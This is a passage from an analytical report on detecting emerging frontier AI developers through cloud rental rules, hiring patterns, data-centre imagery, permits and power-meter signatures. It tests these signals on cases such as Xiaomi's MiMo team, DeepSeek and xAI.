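Like Britain's control on inverters, the rule could help analysts inside government, because officials will learn about data centres and their customers from licence applications. How much they learn will depend on what BIS treats as significant. A threshold set for giant leases would miss a Chinese newcomer that rents 4,000 H100e from each of several providers. The rule also gives such customers a new reason to rent through a company registered in Singapore or Dubai. It is only two weeks old, so there is no evidence yet on how many have done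 so.

### Whose rules reach the operator

A cloud provider can comply with that rule only if it knows who its customers are. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of customers who train AI on their servers, as banks do with account holders. Shah, who used to work on national security at the department, and Feldman wrote in September 2026 that the proposal was "effectively dead". Providers still collect names for billing, but the named customer may be a front company. The November rule might revive some of these checks indirectly, since a provider that wants a licence will have to give credible information about its customers.

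American identification rules could apply well beyond the United States, because a state can claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used news, government and industry sources for 193 countries to identify 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of their total value. Among projects described as involving AI, the figures were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and accounted for 5% of the total value, but these figures are probably underestimates because China publishes little about its facilities.

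The researchers found no named operator for 53% of the projects, which make up 36% of the value. The American share by value could therefore be anywhere from 48%, if none of those operators are American, to 84%, if all of them are. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction, and the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power. Even at 48%, the US government could put questions to the operators of about half of this capacity without another government's help.

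It is less clear whether the operators could answer. Equinix, which the study counts as an American operator, mainly leases space to customers who bring their own servers. Such a landlord knows who its tenants are and how much electricity they use, but probably not what their servers compute or who has rented time on them.

Richardson and colleagues see operators, who can act on chips that have already been exported, as a complement to export controls. They build on a 2024 proposal by Lennart Heim and others that cloud companies keep records of large users, verify what developers report about their computing, and enforce rules if necessary. China could use its own operators in the same way. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

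### Objections from customers and providers

Many customers would dislike having their cloud provider monitor their work. Hospitals and banks rent servers on the understanding that nobody looks inside, and a developer's experiments are among its most valuable secrets. Supporters of reporting can reply that the billing system already records chip counts, hours and the customer's identity, and that a threshold of several thousand chips would spare nearly all hospitals and banks. This reply answers the objection to counting chips, but it is weaker for traffic measurements, which the provider needs to distinguish training from serving and which could reveal when a developer is about to finish a model.

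Developers also worry about who at the provider would see the information. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell their own AI products, and Anthropic told investors that what they learn from its use of their clouds "could inform their competitive strategies". A reporting rule could make this worse if it led providers to study their customers more closely. The risk would be lower if a separate compliance team sent the figures directly to a government agency, although the customer would have to trust that the team really was separate. Anthropic has also chosen to depend less on competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease capacity from other companies that find the sites and power and manage the data centres, paying $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

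Providers also complain that customers who don't want to identify themselves will go elsewhere, and some surely would. But a developer that needs 30,000 recent chips in one place has few providers to choose from, and American companies run a large share of the biggest sites abroad. Smaller customers could move more easily, for instance to one of the many operators that Richardson and colleagues could not name.

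## Reading hiring and the movement of researchers

A developer that spreads its computing across several cloud providers still needs people who can train a model on it. Many organisations use AI accelerators, but few need a specialist in training large models from scratch, so hiring can be a more specific signal than chip purchases, and sometimes an earlier one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Tracking chip purchases would miss work on that scale, but someone might notice if five researchers left Google for the same unknown company.

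The number of people to watch is fairly small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds up the contributors named for six models, from 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and gets 2,708. It estimates about 5,000 for all the top companies, because some, such as Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough detail to count. It also quotes David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". An analyst could follow 150 careers by hand, but Luan was describing people with an established reputation, and a new developer may entrust its compute to someone no analyst is following.

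### Roles that point to training

A product team usually builds something, such as a customer-service assistant, on an existing model. It needs software engineers and perhaps a few people who can fine-tune a model. A team that trains its own large model needs several other kinds of specialist.

| Role | The work | Who else hires for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Uses small experiments to choose the design, size and data of a much larger model | Very few organisations |
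| Distributed-training engineer | Splits one model across thousands of chips and keeps the run going when some fail | Chip makers, cloud companies, large advertising businesses |
| Cluster network engineer | Connects the chips so that they can exchange results quickly | Cloud companies, supercomputing centres |
| Pretraining data engineer | Collects and filters enormous amounts of text | Search companies, data suppliers |
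| Reinforcement learning engineer | Links the software that generates a model's answers to the software that trains it | Companies that adapt open-weight models, robotics firms |
| AI application engineer | Connects a product to an existing model | Almost any large company |

The combination of roles a company hires for is more informative than any single role. A neocloud needs network engineers but has no reason to employ pretraining researchers, so hiring can help distinguish companies that rent out compute from those that develop models, which sales records can't do.

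Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 organisations have more than 4,000 H100e and ten of them are preparing a frontier model. All ten advertise for AI application engineers, but so do 170 of the others. Six of the ten advertise for pretraining researchers, as do ten of the others. An analyst who flagged every organisation advertising for application engineers would flag 180, ten of them correctly. An analyst who flagged only those advertising for pretraining researchers would flag 16, six of them correctly, but would miss four developers. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1 for application engineer advertisements and 11 for pretraining researcher advertisements.

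### Where to look for staff moves

Job advertisements help most when they describe the work. A request for experience with Megatron, software for training one model on many chips, suggests a serious training effort, but "experience with large language models" is too vague to show much. Companies take advertisements down once they fill the job, so an analyst needs dated copies. Epoch AI's daily archive covers Anthropic and OpenAI, which are already well known. A similar archive of advertisements from several hundred large users of chips would be more useful for finding new developers.

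Professional profiles show who took a job, but people write their own and may update them late or list their employer only as a "stealth start-up". Research papers usually list each author's institution, but they can appear months after the work was done. Departures from known laboratories are often the earliest clue. One researcher leaving is ordinary, but it is more interesting if four members of the same pretraining team leave within a few months and none names a new employer.

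### The silence of American physicists

Researchers can also reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. The best-known example involves Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Flyorov noticed that new papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in American journals. He correctly concluded that there was a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, later recalled that the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery had also helped convince the Soviets, according to the bookseller Ptak.

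Flyorov was right, but the silence could also have meant that American physicists were doing other war work. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists there were doing such work. Flyorov had already failed to persuade his colleagues and government officials.

Soviet intelligence sources had alerted the government before Flyorov did. They reported a massive British and American effort shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. Stalin authorised new Soviet work in September 1942, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, but the review says it is unclear whether Flyorov's letter made a difference by itself. The missing papers were probably most valuable as independent support for the spies' reports.

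When researchers stop publishing, it is weaker evidence in AI because commercial laboratories routinely keep their training methods secret, and it is normal for a researcher who joins one to stop. It would be more suspicious if most of a university group that had published every few months stopped at about the same time, especially if its members listed no new employer.

### What studies of job advertisements measure

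Economists have used job advertisements to study technology in far more companies than an analyst could follow by hand. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) uses a nearly complete collection of American online advertisements, excluding those from staffing companies, and treats mentions of generative AI as a sign that the employer uses it. Its results strongly match what companies said on earnings calls when compared by industry. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method picks out the right companies within an industry, since banks might mention AI more often than hotels in both sources even if the advertisements pointed to the wrong banks. The study also notes that advertisements measure demand for staff, not actual hiring.

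*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) links more than 200 million Chinese job advertisements from 2015 to 2023 with patents and company accounts. This shows that researchers can analyse advertisements in bulk for China too. But the study covers only listed companies and their subsidiaries, so it would leave out an independent start-up.

Neither study tests whether advertisements predict a frontier training effort, so neither gives the error rates an analyst would need. The likelihood ratio of 11 in the example above is only an illustration. A lack of advertisements is even harder to interpret. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) points out that online vacancies are not a random sample of all vacancies. A company that recruits privately may not advertise online at all.

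### Xiaomi hires Luo Fuli

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, already had a large-model team when it recruited Luo Fuli, a key developer of DeepSeek-V2. The investor site Longport reported that the team was formed in April 2023, had grown to more than 1,200 people and had 59 openings in Beijing. The figure of 1,200 may include other AI staff, since it seems high compared with the 199 authors listed on the DeepSeek-V3 paper.

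Reports in late 2024 claimed that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had recruited Luo with a salary of tens of millions of yuan and that the company was building a cluster of 10,000 GPUs (Pandaily, *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team*, 2025). Depending on the type of GPU, the cluster could have been above or below the alarm level of 4,000 H100e. Xiaomi launched its first large language model, MiMo, in April 2025 (Ngo, *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi*, 2025). At that point, Luo still hadn't confirmed the move.

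The next clue was *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, an October 2025 paper by Ma, Zhang and colleagues. It proposed a way to stop reinforcement learning from collapsing in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. Six of the seven authors listed Xiaomi, Peking University or both as their affiliation, but Luo, a corresponding author, listed none.

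On 12 November 2025 Luo announced that she was leading the MiMo team. On 17 December she presented MiMo-V2-Flash, itself a mixture-of-experts model, and said it ranked among the top two open-source models in the world (TMTPost, *Luo Fuli Debuts Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash MoE Model at 2025 Ecosystem Partner Conference* (2025)). Xiaomi released a later model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on 22 September 2026. On an outside measure, the Artificial Analysis index, it scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model at the time, while its predecessor had scored 26 (金融界, *消息称小米大模型负责人罗福莉晋升至22级，已是小米职级体系最高级别* (2026)). Given IFP's estimate of how far Chinese models lag, MiMo-V2.6-Pro was probably within the one-year margin.

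| Signal | Time before MiMo-V2-Flash | Time before MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of the job offer and GPU cluster | About 12 months | About 21 months |
| First MiMo model | 8 months | 17 months |
| Paper with Luo as an author | 2 months | 11 months |
| Luo's announcement | 5 weeks | 10 months |

Luo's announcement gave almost no useful warning of MiMo-V2-Flash because it came only five weeks before the model's release. A new leader could not produce such a model in that time, so most of the work must have been done earlier, with or without her. She did not disclose when she had joined, according to The Standard's *AI prodigy Luo Fuli joins Xiaomis large model team*. An analyst who read author lists would have connected her with Xiaomi a month before the announcement, through a paper whose subject also suggested what kind of model the company was working on.

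The reports from late 2024 gave far more lead time, but they were unconfirmed. An analyst who treated the offer as a completed hire might have counted the hire many months too early, a mistake similar to counting chips as delivered when they have only been ordered.

Luo's contribution is hard to estimate. 金融界 attributes the jump in MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score to additional computation for reinforcement learning, which a company with fewer chips could not have supplied. People also remember Xiaomi's case because it succeeded. Estimating how reliable senior hires are as a signal would require also counting companies whose star recruits never produced a strong model.

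### When hiring misleads

Some companies hire a famous researcher mainly to impress investors. The Chinese press had called Luo an "AI prodigy", so hiring her would have brought Xiaomi publicity even without a serious training effort. An analyst can check whether the company also hires less famous specialists, such as network engineers, who bring little publicity. The recruit's role matters too. In August 2026 Xiaomi reportedly hired Kong Tao, who had led ByteDance's robotics team, but TechNode's *Former ByteDance robotics head reportedly joins Xiaomi* (2026) describes his new job as leading work on models for robots, so it would have been a mistake to count him as evidence for a general-purpose model.

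A company may hire its most important people without advertising. Lei Jun reportedly recruited Luo personally, and a company that buys a start-up gets a complete team without posting a vacancy. Because that team already knows how to work together, it may produce a model soon after the purchase. Analysts should therefore watch acquisitions as well as vacancies.

Students and contractors in other countries may work for a developer without appearing on its staff list. Ma, the October paper's lead author, did the work as an intern at Xiaomi, and three of the seven authors belonged to both Xiaomi and Peking University. A state could use a similar arrangement to keep researchers at their universities while they worked on a secret project. Small projects are even harder to detect because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

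AI agents could weaken the signal much more. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research in the future, perhaps all of it, and points out that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Scher argues that most AI research currently needs both experts and computing power, but would then need only computing power. Agents will probably replace ordinary engineers before they replace the few people who decide what to train. If so, vacancies will fall first, and moves by senior researchers will stay informative for longer. Eventually, though, a newcomer may need so few people that chips become the better signal again.

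### Monitoring where researchers work

Some researchers want governments to monitor employment directly. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include this measure. Scher is the lead author of both, so they are not fully independent endorsements.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning some AI research and letting an international body monitor the employment of people who used to do that research or who work in neighbouring fields. The United States and China could also interview them. The proposal cites the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. Countries set up the center in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, so it is a better precedent for offering scientists jobs than for monitoring them.

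The main objection to such a system is that it would monitor people who have done nothing wrong. Changing jobs is legal, and a researcher may have good reasons not to tell a government about it, particularly a foreign one. Scher himself warns that without adequate safeguards, verification measures could lead to political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Researchers who feared being watched might also stop publishing or leave the field, and an analyst could mistake their silence for secret work.

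Estimates of how many people would be affected have varied a lot, which weakens any reply from supporters that the group is small. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote of hundreds to thousands of relevant experts, including chip designers, while Scher's 2026 paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable figure for AI researchers alone. Including "neighbouring fields" could make the group larger still.

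Whistleblowing is less intrusive because it relies on people who choose to come forward. Scher's 2026 paper ranks whistleblowing and intelligence gathering among the measures most likely to expose covert projects, and suggests copying an American financial regulator that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Frits Veerman's ignored warnings about Khan show that officials also have to be willing to listen. An analyst who only wants to find emerging developers can avoid most of the privacy problem by counting the specialists each company seeks instead of keeping files on individual researchers.

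## Confirming a suspicion from sites, cooling and power

A large chip purchase or a group of senior hires may make an analyst suspect a training effort. The analyst can then check whether the organisation has a building with enough power and cooling to run the chips.

### What the chips need around them

At a site in Abilene, Texas, Nvidia's Blackwell chips need about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power (the power the computing equipment itself draws) per H100e. A newcomer with 30,000 H100e of similar chips would need about 24 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its catalogue of AI data centres, assumes that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20% at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon and 40% elsewhere. At 40%, the newcomer would need about 34 megawatts in total.

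The newcomer therefore has to buy transformers to take that much power from the grid, or gas turbines to generate it. It also has to buy chillers or cooling towers, and usually diesel generators for backup. Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, the building, land and utility works would cost about $290 million.

Orders for this equipment are weak evidence alone, because hospitals, hotels and factories buy it too. High electricity use can also come from cryptocurrency mining. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. An analyst can learn more by comparing the equipment with a chip purchase. A buyer with 30,000 H100e and no cooling is probably renting space or, like Company-1 in the Supermicro case, may be passing the chips on. A company that installs 34 megawatts of cooling and power without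 an obvious use for it deserves a closer look even if nobody has reported a chip order.

### Finding the building

Epoch AI usually starts with a news story, company announcement or social media post that gives a rough location. It then searches free, low-resolution satellite images for newly cleared land and buys sharper images of promising places. For example, after the *New York Times* reported Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched Madison County, found a large clearing, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

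An analyst can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by looking for three features together: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Identifying most of these features requires images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and making out the fans on a chiller requires pixels under 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, which is affordable for one suspicious site but not for a whole country.

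Permits can reveal plans before construction is visible in photographs. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application gives the number and capacity of the generators. Developers often install enough generators to power the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest sites, so total generator capacity is only a rough guide to the site's power demand. Air permits often list specific turbine models too, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects.

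Requests for grid connections are harder to use. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that there is no public queue of data centres to download, and that developers hide behind holding companies for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. Some grid operators do announce large new loads, which an analyst can compare with chip deliveries in the same region.

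### Abilene in numbers

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, which has eight similar buildings, is a good example because several companies have disclosed figures that outsiders can compare with the images. Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power in four steps.

1. **Identify the cooling.** Images of Abilene show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI recognised as air-cooled chillers. It estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the number of fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
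2. **Convert cooling to IT power.** The formula is capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an overhead, which allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. For Abilene, the developer Crusoe had also reported the result directly: 103 megawatts per building.
3. **Check the total power.** Adding 40% gives 144 megawatts per building. Epoch AI had six estimates of this figure, from 139 to 190, and settled on 147. Eight buildings would need about 1,180 megawatts, which fits the site's two substations of 200 and 1,000 megawatts.
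4. **Convert power to chips.** A Blackwell chip of the kind installed there draws about 1,200 watts, and the rest of the server and network multiplies this by 1.74. Dividing 103 megawatts by the result gives about 49,000 chips, or 123,000 H100e at 2.5 each.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a computing capacity of 127,000 H100 equivalents for the first building and 1.02 million for all eight. In September 2026, an Oracle executive said the company had delivered six buildings to the customer with a total of 618 megawatts, an average of 103 megawatts each.

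The images also gave early warning. Land clearing began in May 2024, about 16 months before the first building was fully running. The building had its chillers by late June 2025, which left about three months' warning for an analyst who had missed the clearing.

Forecasts of completion are less reliable. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass a gigawatt of total power in July 2026. Its later estimates indicate that this happened around the start of November. Plans can also change after construction starts, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

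### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. Where the researchers had another figure to compare with, such as a known number of chips, the model's predictions were closer, at 77% to 118% of that figure. But they had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Their additional analysis suggests that four out of five IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

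Even an accurate figure for cooling capacity can lead an analyst to overestimate a site's computing power. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers. The model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit document implies almost exactly the same figure. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips. An analyst who had only the cooling figure could have overestimated the computing power by a factor of more than two.

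Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building, or the power they use. Epoch AI partly addresses this by inferring the chip type from the owner's known purchases. That works for Google, but nobody has purchase records for a newcomer.

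How much computing power a site's electricity can support depends heavily on the chip type. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, so 24 megawatts there would support only about 11,000 H100e instead of 30,000. The less efficient chips also make a Chinese cluster easier to see, because it needs more cooling for the same computing power.

Images can reveal a lot about a data center when the company discloses little, as with Huawei's site in Horinger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere on the site have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lowers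 this estimate to 216 megawatts because about 76% of racks in the area are reportedly in use.

Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, judging by parked cars, water vapour above a cooling tower, and the coloured "ghosts" that turning fans leave in satellite images. The site had an estimated 81,000 H100e in operation, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the low figure is nine times the alarm level of 4,000, so the uncertainty hardly affects the decision to investigate.

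### How much of the world the catalogue covers

In November 2025, Epoch AI's catalogue held 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported 27% for July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites for September. The estimate was 46% by 3 December, and the catalogue now lists 99 sites.

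The catalogue's coverage has roughly tripled in 13 months, although the 90% interval for the latest figure runs from 30% to 79%. But Epoch AI mostly prioritises the largest sites, and it warns that many data centres under 100 megawatts may be too obscure for it to find. A newcomer's 34-megawatt building is well below that size, so its absence from the catalogue is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

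Coverage is also harder to judge in China. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 data centres there for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found that published estimates of the country's total capacity differed 15-fold. Specialists can disagree about well-known American sites too. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's Indiana campus to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

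### Small and hidden sites

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier to detect data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. They don't say how many larger facilities the sample included, so the perfect score is hard to evaluate.

Four misses are also too few to establish much, since a classifier that could find half of all small facilities would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the results give no evidence about facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of about 10,000 H100e is based on this single analysis, and that more effort might find smaller sites.

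They support the limit by comparing what facilities of different sizes look like from outside.

| Facility | Power | Visible cooling | What it resembles | Data centres worldwide with more power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of its size | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Somewhere between the other two rows |
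| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building | 10,000–30,000 |

The largest of these facilities stands out because it needs so much cooling for its floor area. It occupies about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The smallest fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, so it is harder to spot. Small facilities are also hard to find in electricity records, because a steady load of 0.1 megawatts does not stand out among millions of mid-size commercial customers.

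Chips at the alarm level of 4,000 H100e need only about 3 megawatts if they are Blackwells, or 8 if they are Huawei's. Satellite images could therefore help confirm a purchase of that size if the analyst already had an address, but an analyst doing a general search would probably miss it.

All this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. That range includes the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations. They also call concealment under-investigated, so a government with good intelligence might be considerably better or worse at finding such sites than this range suggests.

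These signs are even weaker if a developer spreads one training run across many sites. The analyst then has to connect the sites through their owners, suppliers or network links.

### Detecting training at the power meter

Images can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a model or serving customers, which its electricity use might reveal. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips pause about once a second to exchange results, and the site's power demand falls and rises with this cycle. Serving customers also makes power demand fluctuate, but less regularly.

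Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this beat. They simulated a data centre whose main job, with 90% of the peak AI load, was either training or inference. In both cases, several smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. They used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

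They also simulated operators who knew about the detector and tried to evade it. For the hardest case, they simulated 200 day-long runs and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% per run. The method detected 44% of the runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would not have helped with most of the remaining 13%. But in a test with a small language model, evasion took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

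These error rates would be excellent if they held in practice. Suppose operators have promised not to train large models at 1,000 monitored data centres, and they break that promise at ten of them in the way that is hardest to detect. The method would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about one of the other 990, which is far more accurate than monitoring chip purchases alone could be.

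Nobody has tested the method on a real facility. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real data. Some legitimate work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, also has a regular rhythm and could set off the detector. The method would also detect any smaller training jobs the site has permission to run.

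An outside analyst can't use this method without the operator's cooperation, because someone has to install a fast, secure meter at the site. It is better suited to checking declared data centres under an international agreement than to finding unknown developers. If a training run were spread over several sites, a meter at one of them would record only part of it.

### A site without a name

The users of a well-documented site may still be unknown. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data centre or how much of the site each user occupies. Its entry for Omaha marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user, although Google owns the chips. Its entry for Horinger lists Huawei as the owner but lists no users, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many customers.

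At Abilene, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI's role is known from company statements, and the chillers and substations would not have led an analyst to it. A less famous tenant might not make such statements.

If the analyst already suspects a tenant, the site can still help with timing. A company that has leased a new building can't start a large training run there until the cooling works. If images show the fans turning for the first time in March, the analyst can rule out a model trained there in January and start watching for one later in the year.

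## Testing the signals on developers that have already emerged

An analyst can test the signals from chips, leases, hires and buildings on organisations whose results are already clear. A fair test uses only what outsiders could have read at the time, because a purchase first disclosed three years later gave outsiders no warning. Most of the dates below are therefore publication dates. "Near-frontier" means that a model was at most about a year behind the best models when it was released.

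### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. In 2019 High-Flyer built a computer with 1,100 GPUs, and in 2021 it invested about 1 billion yuan in a second one with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. These figures come from *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), a May 2023 interview with the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Only four other Chinese companies, all major technology companies, had as many such chips in mid-2022, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. SemiAnalysis notes that High-Flyer bought the A100s before any export restrictions, so no licence application could have alerted an official.

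An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so High-Flyer's cluster was equivalent to roughly 3,200 H100e. That is below the alarm level of 4,000 for late 2026, but the same method would have given a far lower level in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3, the outstanding model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If efficiency improved between 1.8-fold and sixfold over the following year, a newcomer could have matched GPT-3 in 90 days with 16 to 54 H100e, or about 50 to 170 A100s. High-Flyer had about 60 times the higher number. But an alarm set at 170 A100s would probably have flagged a great many universities and other companies too.

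The cluster's design suggested that it was not built for large language models. An, Bi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* that they chose a cheaper version of the A100 because popular models in 2021 mostly had under a billion parameters and needed little memory. Each server had one network card for its eight GPUs, compared with nine in Nvidia's standard server. The whole cluster cost about half as much as one built from standard servers and reached about 83% of the speed on basic arithmetic. Once large language models became popular, the engineers added direct links between the GPUs, which the original design had left room for. An order for those links would have been a much more specific signal than the order for the chips, but the engineers published these details only in August 2024.

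WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* gives the ordinary explanation that High-Flyer used the chips to analyse financial data. Liang told 于 that investing alone would have needed only a few cards and that the main reason for the purchase was curiosity about AI. He said this after the fund had decided to build large models, when it was easy to see the purchase as farsighted. An analyst who learned of the purchase in 2021 would have been right to assume at first that the chips were for trading.

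High-Flyer gave a much clearer signal on 11 April 2023, when it announced that it would build large models. In the May interview, Liang said that the new company, DeepSeek, was aiming for artificial general intelligence and would not build applications. He also said that it had been hiring since late 2022 and had filled its core technical jobs mainly with new graduates and people a year or two out of university, so an analyst looking for senior researchers leaving famous laboratories would probably have found nothing.

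DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, 20 months after the announcement, and the better-known R1 followed in January 2025. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, which puts them well within the one-year margin. If DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, also counts, the lead time is 13 months.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the South China Morning Post reported, rather than on the A100s that had made High-Flyer stand out. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. The United States stopped sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, so if DeepSeek bought its chips legally, it did so by then, about 14 months before V3. But most public estimates of its total stock came after R1 had made it famous. CSIS cites one estimate of 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, about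 24 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

In early 2025 CSIS wrote that six months earlier few people in the West, apart from "obsessive AI professionals", had heard of DeepSeek. By then the interview with Liang, which included the number of chips, the plan and the state of hiring, had been available in Chinese for well over a year.

### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI produced several signals within about six weeks. By early March 2023, Musk had hired two former researchers from Google's DeepMind. A report that he had bought 10,000 GPUs for Twitter came more than a month later, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*. Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* (2023) covered the same report on 12 April. On 14 April, a business filing surfaced showing that Musk had founded a company called X.AI in Nevada on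 9 March (IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023)). The following week, *Elon Musk Launches Generative AI Initiative X.AI* (2023) named Igor Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss, both formerly of DeepMind, as apparently leading it.

The hires and the new company were better evidence of a new frontier effort than the chips. Early reports suggested that Twitter might use the chips to improve its search function or rebuild its advertising business. The number of chips also left their total computing power unclear, since 10,000 A100s would be about 3,200 H100e and 10,000 H100s would be about three times as many. Musk had also just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so an analyst who relied on his public statements would have thought a new frontier effort less likely.

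xAI released Grok-1 on 3 November 2023. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), it scored 73.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had powered the first version of ChatGPT about 11 months earlier, so Grok-1 was only just within the one-year margin. It also scored 59% on a Hungarian school mathematics exam, between Claude 2 with 55% and GPT-4 with 68%. The exam came out after xAI had collected its training data, which makes it less likely that Grok-1 had memorised the answers.

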